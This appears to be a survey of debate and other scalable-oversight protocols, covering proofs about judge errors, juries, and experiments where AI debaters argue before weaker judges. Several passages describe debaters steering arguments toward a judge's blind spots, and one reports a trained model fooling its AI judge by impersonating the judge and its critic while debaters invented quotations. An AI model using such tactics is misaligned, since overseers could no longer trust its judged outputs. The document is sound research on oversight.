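| Algebraic, five layers of questions | any liar | $d/\varepsilon = 500$ | $d(\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n) \approx 1{,}000{,}000$ |
| Fingerprint | liars with limited computing power | $1/\varepsilon = 100$ | $1/\varepsilon + n = 1{,}100$ |
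| Rewinding | any liar the judge can fully rewind | $1/\varepsilon = 100$ | about 1,100, after reading the plan once |

In the first protocol, the judge can use more human judgements to reduce its computing. A plan that still works when 1% of replies are changed also works when 0.1% are, so the judge may use the smaller value. It then needs 1,000 human judgements but only about 22,000 computing steps. This is rarely worthwhile, because a minute of a person's time costs far more than a thousand machine steps. In the last two protocols, the judge's computing time after its one reading of the plan no longer depends on the plan's size, so more human judgements would save almost no computing.

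Guan and colleagues also ran their protocol with a classifier as the oracle. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and the plan takes a majority vote over many random sets of six. With 67 million votes, the judge needed a median of about 76 queries to reduce the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion. By the formula for random checks, 76 queries are enough only if overturning the result would require changing roughly 30% of the votes, so these votes were very lopsided. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the same certainty would take about 2,760 queries. The judge used less computing time than running the plan only when there were more than about seven million votes, and Alice needed about 60 times as long as running the plan.

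Rewinding fails if Alice can keep notes somewhere the judge doesn't reset, which would be a problem with an AI agent that can write files or send messages.

A written report from Alice can't fully replace the questioning either. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves this for reports that anyone can check. Even if a plan survives changes to a quarter of its replies, a judge who makes far fewer queries than the plan can't make the risk of accepting a false report negligible, however long the report is.

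### When the oracle is a polynomial

The judge could do much better if it could ask about clause $(5,7)$. Chen and colleagues show this for oracles that are low-degree polynomials that the judge may query at any number. Alice commits to a polynomial $G$ that passes through all the plan's questions and a polynomial $F$ that passes through the replies. The judge picks a random number $u$ and asks the oracle whether $F(u)$ is the right reply to $G(u)$. If Alice misreported even one reply, $F$ differs from the correct polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so one question will almost certainly expose her, even if the plan is not robust at all.

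A database, such as a copy of the web, can be turned into a polynomial of this kind. But each value between the real entries depends on the whole database, so the judge has to trust whoever calculates it. No one can calculate such values for a person's judgement. Chen and colleagues regard the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

### The second debater's price

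Chen and colleagues object that debate needs a truthful system, and Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted. One-prover protocols have an advantage here because, if the plan is robust, the judge will probably catch a lying Alice whatever her training has taught her to want. In debate, an error can go unchallenged if the two systems cooperate or share a blind spot.

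This advantage depends on assuming that the result is robust to some errors in people's replies. Chen and colleagues think the assumption is natural, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every one of their replies isn't very meaningful. But their own first example is a long legal contract, which a single bad clause is enough to spoil. They suggest making plans robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority.

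As with fragile arguments, voting doesn't help with the contract of 1,000 clauses. Changing just over half of the replies about one clause changes the result, so $\varepsilon$ stays below 1 in 2,000 however many people the plan asks. The judge would need $2/\varepsilon$ checks, which is more than 4,000, or over four times as many as judging every clause once. This calculation is not in the paper. If an honest Bob can find the bad clause, the contract doesn't need to be robust, and the judge needs only one check.

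Protocols with one prover also require a description of the plan before they start. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives this as one reason its results can't be ranked against those of Chen and colleagues, since in debate Alice can propose the sub-claims as she goes. Chen and colleagues say that handling tasks nobody knows how to describe is an open problem.

Some two-debater protocols don't make full use of the second debater, Bob. When Bob samples sub-claims by their fractional block sensitivity, a judge with enough computing power could compute his weights and sample the sub-claims itself, so Bob would not be needed. The number of claims to settle would stay the same, unless Bob would have searched for the error beforehand.

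The table below compares how many questions a person is asked for a plan with a million human judgements and at most a 1% chance of a wrong verdict. The bottom row assumes that people's replies are fixed.

| | One wrong reply can change the result | Plan survives 1% of wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | at least 980,000 | about 460 |
| Alice and an honest Bob who can find the error | 1 | 1 |

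A larger step size greatly changes only one of these numbers. If one of the stronger judge's judgements covers a thousand of the weaker judge's, Alice alone needs about 980 questions instead of 980,000 for the fragile plan. For the robust plan, she still needs about 460 if $\varepsilon$ stays the same, because the number of random checks doesn't depend on the length of the plan. Developers who don't trust Bob can therefore replace him with a few hundred human judgements when the plan is robust, but they need a judge who can take much larger steps when it is fragile.

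## When the judge gets single steps wrong

Every debate described so far ends with the judge settling one small claim, and every theorem assumes that the judge settles it correctly. UK AISI says such methods aim to turn harder problems into easier ones on which developers can rely on human judgement. The oracle models don't address whether people are reliable on the easier problems, because the oracle's replies are correct by definition.

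In the prime-counting debate, Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are actually 18. Suppose the judge answers from memory instead of dividing, and believes that 57, which is $3 \times 19$, is prime. At each split, Alice puts the extra prime in the half that contains 57 and gives the true count for the other half. Every false count that Bob can dispute leads to 57, which the judge calls prime, so Alice always wins. If she had claimed the true number, a dishonest Bob could have led the judge to 57 and won.

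This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the judge would also count 19 after going through all 64 numbers. A sound debate produces the verdict the judge would reach after careful consideration, even if that verdict reflects misconceptions the judge still has.

UK AISI therefore splits its argument that debate rewards correct answers into two claims. Let $M$ be the full computation, which goes through every argument and counterargument and queries a judge about each line of debate. The first claim is that debate gives nearly the same answers as $M$, and the theorems concern this claim. The second is that $M$'s answers are mostly true. Because a model imitates the human judge in most debates, this requires limits on both people's systematic errors and the model's errors in imitating them.

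UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. In mathematics, developers can compare people's judgements with known answers, but good results there may not carry over to subjects without known answers. In those subjects, developers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Nobody has established what level of systematic error would be low enough.

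### Noise, and how it grows

Random mistakes are the easiest to deal with. If the judge gets 57 wrong only one time in ten, Alice wins with her false claim in one debate out of ten. Honesty is still the better strategy, and UK AISI expects errors of this kind to average out over training. Developers can also put the question to several people, as the 2023 protocol does when replies vary.

Mistakes matter more when a conclusion rests on many judgements. Suppose an argument is $\rho$-stable at every split, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest chance of a wrong reply to any single question at the bottom. By the definition of stability, the chance of a wrong answer one level up is at most $\rho\epsilon$. The same inequality applies to the next level, with $\rho\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$. After $d$ levels,

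$$P[\text{wrong answer at the top}] \le \rho^d \epsilon.$$

This bound follows from the definition Brown-Cohen and colleagues give in their paper on prover-estimator debate, though they do not state it there. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, errors can grow about a thousandfold.

| $\rho$ | Levels | Growth of the error | Error per question that keeps the top below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1,024 | 1 in 10,000 |
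| 4 | 7 | 16,384 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 4 | 10 | about 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 20 | about 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

The last row is the halving debate about a million steps, all of which have to be right.

Errors grow this fast only if they occur together. Suppose that two thirds of all papers on a subject support a claim, and that the supporting papers are split equally among four statistical methods. For each method, 1% of reviewers misunderstand it and reject every paper that uses it, and no reviewer misunderstands more than one. Each supporting paper then has a 1% chance of being wrongly rejected. But if one reviewer judges every paper, there is a 4% chance that this reviewer rejects a quarter of the supporting papers, which leaves exactly half of all papers in support instead of a majority. If a different reviewer judged each paper, the same 1% error rate would almost never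 overturn the result.

When mistakes are independent, a majority vote can achieve even the smallest error rate in the table. If 27 people are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong about once in 18 million questions.

The bound also depends on how large a claim the judge can settle. With $\rho = 4$, a judge who can settle claims three levels higher removes three factors of 4 from the bound, so this judge can be wrong 64 times as often per claim without changing the bound. Larger steps therefore lower the bound only if the error rate rises less than fourfold per level. A judge who settles much larger claims but gets noticeably more of them wrong can make the final verdict worse.

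### Mistakes that a debater can foresee

The bound is useful only if the judge has a small chance of error on every question. A judge that always wrongly calls 57 prime has an error rate of 1 on that question, however low its average error rate is. The bound is then at least 1, so it rules nothing out.

Suppose an argument has a million steps, all of which must be right, and the judge would wrongly accept a false step at 0.1% of them. That leaves 1,000 places where a false step would pass. If Alice can't tell where they are, she must place her false step at random, and the judge catches it in 999 debates out of 1,000. If she can tell, the judge never catches it. The judge's average accuracy is 99.9% in both cases. A judge who is ten times as accurate still leaves 100 such places, and if Alice can find one of them, her false step still passes every time.

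Wrong rejections are just as useful to a dishonest Bob. If the judge would reject a true step in an honest Alice's argument, Bob can defeat her by pointing to it.

Alice doesn't need a theory of the judge's psychology to find the judge's weaknesses, because training rewards whatever wins. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI agents that do safety research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Many of the tasks are fuzzy, meaning that they lack clear criteria and people judge them with systematic errors. Optimisation then concentrates the agents' mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, applies the point to debate in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, since debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

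Repeating the debate doesn't correct a judge's misconception. UK AISI's sketch proposes debating an AI agent's finished research paper $n$ times and using it only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a one in ten chance of passing each debate, independently, its chance of passing five debates is 1 in 100,000. But if it passes because the judge has a misconception, it passes all five.

A debater can't exploit a foreseeable mistake, however, if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. A judge who thinks that 57 is prime will still correctly find that there are fewer than 25 primes below 64. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, a plan with a million judgements that is robust to changes in 1% of them withstands 10,000 wrong replies, wherever they are. A judge who gets 1,000 of its questions wrong, or 0.1%, therefore can't change its result. But this holds only if the plan fixes the questions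 in advance. If Alice writes the argument herself, she can build it mostly from the kinds of question that the judge gets wrong, even if they made up only 0.1% of the plan.

Bob can also get around a judge's mistake if the rules let him break the claim down further. If he may name a factor of 57, the judge only has to check that 3 times 19 is 57. An engineer who believes that a timing bug is harmless may change their mind when Bob goes through it event by event: two payments arrive together, both read the same balance, and the second overwrites the first. The engineer can judge each of these steps correctly despite having misjudged the bug as a whole.

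Some biases affect how a judge rules on the small claims as well as the large one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, discuss judges who favour evidence for what they already believe. Such a judge may misjudge the small claims in the same direction as the large one, in which case splitting them further doesn't help Bob.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with two open versions of the faulty-oracle problem. In one, the oracle may give any wrong answers on an arbitrary subset of questions of limited size. In the other, the subset is random. They add that developers usually train a model to approximate human judgement from a limited number of samples, so the oracle in practice is likely to be flawed even where people are not.

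Errors on a randomly selected subset look much easier to handle. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions as a safeguard. If a random 0.1% of all wordings get a wrong reply, the majority verdict on five wordings is wrong for about one question in 100 million. An argument with a million steps then has about a 1% chance of containing any wrong verdict. This calculation is not in either paper, and it has two weaknesses. First, if Alice can write her argument in 100 million ways, she can search for a version that contains a wrong verdict. Second, people's errors rarely depend on wording. For example, a judge who thinks that 57 is prime will also say that it has no factors except 1 and itself.

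To handle errors in arbitrary places, Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$, and that nobody knows which ones. He hopes developers can deal with known errors by other means. He then proposes the following rule.

1. Bob chooses a classifier, which marks the questions on which he rejects the judge's reply.
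2. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may write the answer himself.
3. The classifier may mark at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions, measured by $\mu$.

An honest Bob marks the questions that people get wrong and fills in the right answers, so a false claim loses even if the judge would have accepted it. A dishonest Bob marks whichever questions hurt Alice most. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on an $\epsilon$-fraction of the questions. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited, because they can use only classifiers they can describe efficiently.

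The rule blocks false claims, but two earlier examples show that it also blocks true claims that depend on a few judgements. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1\%$ and $\mu$ gives equal weight to every question in the plan. If a bank has handled 60% of a million complaints fairly, Bob can overrule 1,000 judgements, people may be wrong about another 1,000, and honest Alice still has her majority. If a contract has 1,000 clauses that must all be acceptable, Bob can overrule the judgement on one, so he can defeat even a perfect contract.

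Choosing $\mu$ is the harder problem. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters ask them at the end of a debate. Suppose people are wrong about 10,000 of the ten million kinds of question they normally receive, or 0.1%. If debaters ask only about those 10,000, the judge is always wrong.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai raised another difficulty. He imagined an oracle that knows whether any program will ever stop, and a debate about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob can overrule every one of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove the answer herself. The same would happen in a debate about one bridge if $\mu$ covers everything that people normally judge. Measuring $\epsilon$ against only the questions in this debate avoids the problem, since Bob can then overrule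 only a few of them. But this assumes that people are nearly always right on questions selected by trained debaters, and training makes that less likely.

A classifier over all possible questions is also far too large for Bob to write down, so Irving borrows an idea from cross-examination. After Bob has seen the question, the developers save a copy of him, called Cliff. Each time the debate reaches a judgement, they restore Cliff from the saved state and ask whether he rejects it. They also draw questions from $\mu$ to check that he doesn't reject too many. Alice and Bob both continue from a point after the copy, so they know what Cliff will do. Cliff, however, has to work out in advance which judgements to reject across the whole argument. Building him up step by step during the debate might help, but Irving doesn't know how to do this when the same question comes up in different branches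 of an argument.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure $\epsilon$ on questions without known answers. Irving replied that if larger teams with more expertise and time give more accurate answers, developers can compare ordinary judgements with those teams' answers, provided they know $\mu$. Otherwise, they can raise $\epsilon$ until debate stops making progress on the tasks they need, and then lower it a little. He conceded that this second method "isn't amazing", since it sets a safety parameter by what developers need debate to do.

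UK AISI's sketch proposes the simpler approach of letting debaters block types of claim that people are likely to misjudge. This works only if someone knows those types beforehand. Because developers can't tell where the judge still fails, the sketch also assumes that every uncaught error does as much harm as possible, and limits the AI system to settings where a few such errors can't cause a disaster.

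### Accuracy, juries and "I don't know"

Better average accuracy helps little by itself. If all million steps have to be right, cutting the judge's foreseeable mistakes from 1,000 to 100 still lets Alice cheat as safely as before. To stop her, the judge must have no foreseeable mistakes on any step she could falsify. If the argument tolerates 10,000 wrong replies, a judge with 1,000 mistakes is already good enough, and improvement matters only when it brings the number of mistakes from above 10,000 to below it.

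Making mistakes harder to foresee can help more than making them rarer. Suppose one person in twenty holds a certain misconception. If Alice knows that such a person will judge, she can exploit the misconception and win every time. If the developers draw the judge at random after she has committed to her argument, she wins one debate in twenty. With a jury of five drawn the same way and deciding by majority vote, she wins about one in 900. Random selection turns one person's systematic error into noise, which a majority vote can reduce.

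Voudouris proposes juries of this kind for debate but warns that they can amplify an error that most people share. If 60% of people hold the misconception, a single judge is wrong 60% of the time, a jury of five 68% of the time, and a jury of hundreds almost always.

Polling several copies of one AI model adds little accuracy because the copies tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports experiments in which language models picked the better of two answers. One copy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, three copies 47.5%, and five copies 48.2%. Errors among copies from the Qwen3 family had correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. By the usual formula for correlated samples, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. Mixing different model families under the same prompt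 also did worse than independent errors would predict.

The pieces of evidence in an argument can share errors too, as when ten studies use the same faulty data set. A better jury doesn't help here, because each juror may correctly find that each study supports the claim. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols, including debate, have a good way of combining such correlated evidence.

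A judge who recognises when a question is too hard avoids a different set of mistakes. Suppose the judge is unsure about 10,000 of the million steps, including 990 of the 1,000 the judge would get wrong. If the judge says "I don't know" to all 10,000, only ten mistakes remain. That reply can't favour either debater, because if it counted for Alice, she could hide a false step anywhere among the 10,000, and if it counted for Bob, he could defeat a true argument by pointing to any of them. The debaters therefore have to split the claim again and argue about a smaller part, which adds a level to that branch of the debate. The extra level takes little work if Bob knows where the error is and a lot if he has to search for it.

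## Experiments with weak and strong judges, read against the models

The theorems assume an honest debater who can find the decisive error, moves that narrow the dispute, and a judge who settles the last claim correctly. Experiments can show how far real debates meet these conditions and what a better judge adds. But most experiments let two debaters argue freely before a judge who reads the whole debate, and none of the theorems covers that setup.

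### A judge who sees four or six pixels

The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues includes an experiment with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. Two debaters see an image, but the judge, a neural network, doesn't. One debater claims the true digit and the other a false one. They take turns revealing pixels, four or six in total, and the debater whose digit the judge then rates more likely wins.

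The judge had learned to recognise digits from four or six random pixels with ink on them. The debaters did no learning, and a search program chose their moves by trying 10,000 continuations on the judge, which brought their play close to optimal.

| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels | Gain from two more pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% | 11.2 points |
| Debate, liar names one false digit at the start | 85.2% | 88.9% | 3.7 points |
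| Debate, any wrong guess counts for the liar | 59.7% | 74.4% | 14.7 points |

When the liar had to name a digit, debate added 37.0 points for the four-pixel judge and 29.5 for the six-pixel judge. The two extra pixels therefore added fewer points with debate than without it, but the debate scores also had less room to rise. The extra pixels removed about the same share of the judge's errors in both cases, 22% without debate and 25% with it. When any wrong guess counted for the liar, debate helped the six-pixel judge more, by 15.0 points against 11.5. The extra pixels also gave each debater another move, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge's reading budget from that of a longer debate.

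Several conditions favoured debate. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, whereas a liar arguing in words can state something false. Having to name a false digit in advance also made lying much harder, as the table shows. Working alone, the judge had to pick one of ten digits, but in the second row it chose between two, so guessing would score 50% instead of 10%. The experiment partly made up for this by letting the liar try all nine false digits and keep the best. One rule hurt the honest debater. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so neither could show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and most successful lies were about 8s and 9s.

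The judge read every pixel it was shown correctly, but no single pixel settled which digit it was, so the judge still had to guess. It could therefore be wrong 11.1% of the time even with a nearly optimal honest debater, who would always win under the PSPACE theorem. The experiment measures how much well-chosen true evidence helps a judge who can read very little, which is different from the question the theorem addresses.

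Irving and colleagues also built a version for people that is closer to the theory. Two people, Alice and Bob, see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue in words, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, Bob has to explain the green some other way, and the argument continues until they disagree about a pixel that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally and reported no numerical results.

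### Hidden passages and visible ones

Later experiments used language. In many of them, the debaters could read a long passage that the judge could not, and debate was compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work. Debate beat consultancy in a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, and in 2024 Khan and colleagues found that selecting language models for persuasiveness made their judges more accurate.

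Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the gain from debate shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the gain came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking. The complexity-theoretic models with a transcript assume that the judge can look up any disputed entry, so these experiments mostly measure what happens when that assumption fails.

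In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind used questions with two possible answers to test judges that were as strong as the debaters or weaker. On questions where the debaters' only advantage was better reasoning, debate slightly beat consultancy. Debate beat the judge's unaided answers for only one of four judges, according to *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, a post that reports similar results on school mathematics.

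Debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge reason, because consultancy can be a weak baseline. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker says that the AI judge in one of these experiments believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half of the cases, such a judge is right only about half the time.

These debates were also free exchanges, held in one continuous transcript with no tree of claims and no instruction to the judge to focus on a single point. In a progress update, Anthropic (2023) explained that it chose this format because it expected it to be less brittle, though it also expected some questions to become extremely laborious to resolve and others perhaps impossible. The theorems reduce the judge's work by narrowing the debate to a single point, which this format does not do.

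### Judges who check and judges who take the critic's word

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a proposer wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge, which saw the problem and the full solution, decided whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. The experiments compared this setup with consultancy, in which only the proposer argues to the judge.

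The gains in the table are in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often a judge who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem instead of relying on what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
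| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The last two differences are within noise, and the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

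The judge's own ability to solve the tasks does not explain the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved more than half of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. A judge that can't find a puzzle's rule can still check an objection that the proposed rule gives the wrong colour in one square. The complexity classes describe the same difference between finding a proof and checking one.

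In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the models' terms, Bob couldn't find the error, so the theorems don't apply to these debates. The judges in those pairs also checked less after the critic spoke, and summarised the critic's opinion instead. A stronger judge would help with the checking, but it can't make up for a Bob who doesn't know where the error is.

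In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A stronger judge could therefore improve the verdicts mainly by noticing when the critic is wrong.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The critic could also agree with the proposer. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about debates of this kind, a reader objected that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that scalable oversight needs tests with adversarial debaters. The reply conceded that the debates were not adversarial. The experiment therefore leaves out the dishonest opponent that the soundness and completeness conditions are about.

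### Trading a weaker judge for another message

In the 2018 model with a fixed number of messages, an extra message can replace extra computing power in the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran an experiment close to this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics with a fixed judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. They used the known answers only to measure the results.

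When Alice argued alone, she learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her answers contained remarks impersonating the judge or Bob. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When Bob, played by the same model, could reply with a critique, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between Alice arguing alone and training on the true answers.

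The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. Without Bob, Alice fooled this judge faster than she had fooled the normal one. Bob's critique improved the weakened judge's accuracy, and a rebuttal by Alice raised it further, nearly to the level the normal judge had reached with the critique alone. In preliminary experiments, a rebuttal made no difference for the normal judge.

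This resembles the trade in the 2018 model, but the debaters did not behave as the model assumes. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and Alice replied in capitals with accusations of her own. The debates ran for only two or three messages, and the debaters did not split claims into sub-claims. The judge also had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was, so checking one step might not have been enough. Even if Bob found a real flaw in the reasoning, the judge might still have had to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong.

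In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested separately whether Bob could find errors and whether he could convince the judge of them. They trained him on Alice's fixed solutions, using the true answers. He quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when his reward depended on leading the judge to the true verdict. They suspect that the judge was stubborn or its feedback noisy. If so, a better judge would have let Bob use what he already knew. That gain can't appear in theoretical models whose judge always settles the last claim correctly.

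Giving this judge more text to read did not help. In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also kept Bob from fully explaining subtle errors.

Other evidence on extra messages is mixed. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94–99% of cases in the pairs that benefited. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* found that rebuttals helped on programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but hurt on formal proofs in Lean. The team sampled 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, and favoured those that did best with the judge, rather than training the debaters. Its judges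 gave single-token verdicts without written reasoning. Rebuttals may therefore help mainly judges who can't work through the problem themselves, as the weakened judge couldn't. However, the Lean result doesn't fit this explanation, and Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main experiments.

### People and language models as judges

Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on the same kind of debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a little-known scientific or technical topic, such as mirror life, with one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The 507 human participants were not experts, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half held a false belief about the topic at the start.

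People's accuracy in judging the same statements rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after. With a single consultant, it did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The instructions for the AI judges below did not assign them any beliefs.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
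| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, the weakest judge in the table, are statistically significant. Debate lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy to about that of a coin toss. Judges with similar starting scores also moved in different directions, so knowing more at the start does not reliably make a judge better at using a debate. The human judges' starting score was low partly because the researchers deliberately balanced true and false beliefs, so it does not measure how well people judge.

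The judges had two short cases for opposite statements and had to decide which sounded right. The debates never narrowed the dispute to a claim the judge could check, so an honest debater might have known where the other side was wrong and still had no way to prove it.

Participants were right more often when they were confident. Among those who read a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% gave the right verdict after reading. Of those who said they were at least 85% sure, 75.0% were right, but they gave only 27.6% of the verdicts. If a rule accepted only these confident verdicts and sent the rest back for more argument, one in four accepted verdicts would still be wrong. The stable-argument bound requires an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 when $\rho = 4$ and the argument has five levels. People may do much better on the small claims at the bottom of an argument than on the whole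 claims these participants judged, but none of these experiments measured the error rate on small claims.

Voting helped people more than it helped AI systems. With votes weighted by confidence, the accuracy of groups of human judges rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. For panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, no way of combining the judgements produced a significant gain from debate, and seven copies did no better than three. Discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, but slightly lowered accuracy in panels of seven copies. This fits the argument that juries help only when their members make different mistakes.

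### Tests of the protocols themselves

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator debate on language models. Alice and Bob both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. The questions came from a reading test with passages of several thousand words. A much more capable model, gpt-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the judge instead of a person and decided the last claim by majority vote over several checks.

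Training did not produce honest debate. The agents learned either to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or to play in ways that gave no information. Guan and Hou conclude that rewards favouring honesty in theory may not lead training towards it, and say the small scale is not the only cause.

Their experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The theorem requires an Alice who can answer every sub-claim correctly and a Bob large enough to correct his probabilities, and a model this small is unlikely to meet either condition on long passages. In tests before training, Bob sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also describe Bob as a trusted agent, whereas the theorem's guarantee for an honest Alice holds against any Bob, including a dishonest one.

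Here the judge was far stronger than the debaters, the reverse of the usual setup. It could reliably settle the last claim, yet the debates still failed. This fits the view of Irving and colleagues that once the judge performs above some threshold, the debaters' capacity is the limit.

None of these experiments includes such a trial of the other protocol for stable arguments, in which Bob samples sub-claims by their sensitivity. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* cites the earlier language-model studies only as "inspired by theoretical debate protocols".

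None of these experiments tests the prediction in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read only about $\log n$ bits, either. The language-model judges read the whole exchange, and the pixel judge read a fixed number of pixels that did not point to any particular step. The finding that judges do as well with only the opening statements comes closest to a test, but an opening statement is still far longer than the few dozen bits in the theorem.

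A direct test would be more informative if it used a judgement that nobody can write out as a circuit, and measured how much the judge has to read to settle the one step that Bob disputes. A test on a fully known calculation, such as the one a digit-recognition network performs, would be easy to run. But it would test little more than the debaters' arithmetic, because the verdict would always match the network's answer if they made no mistakes.
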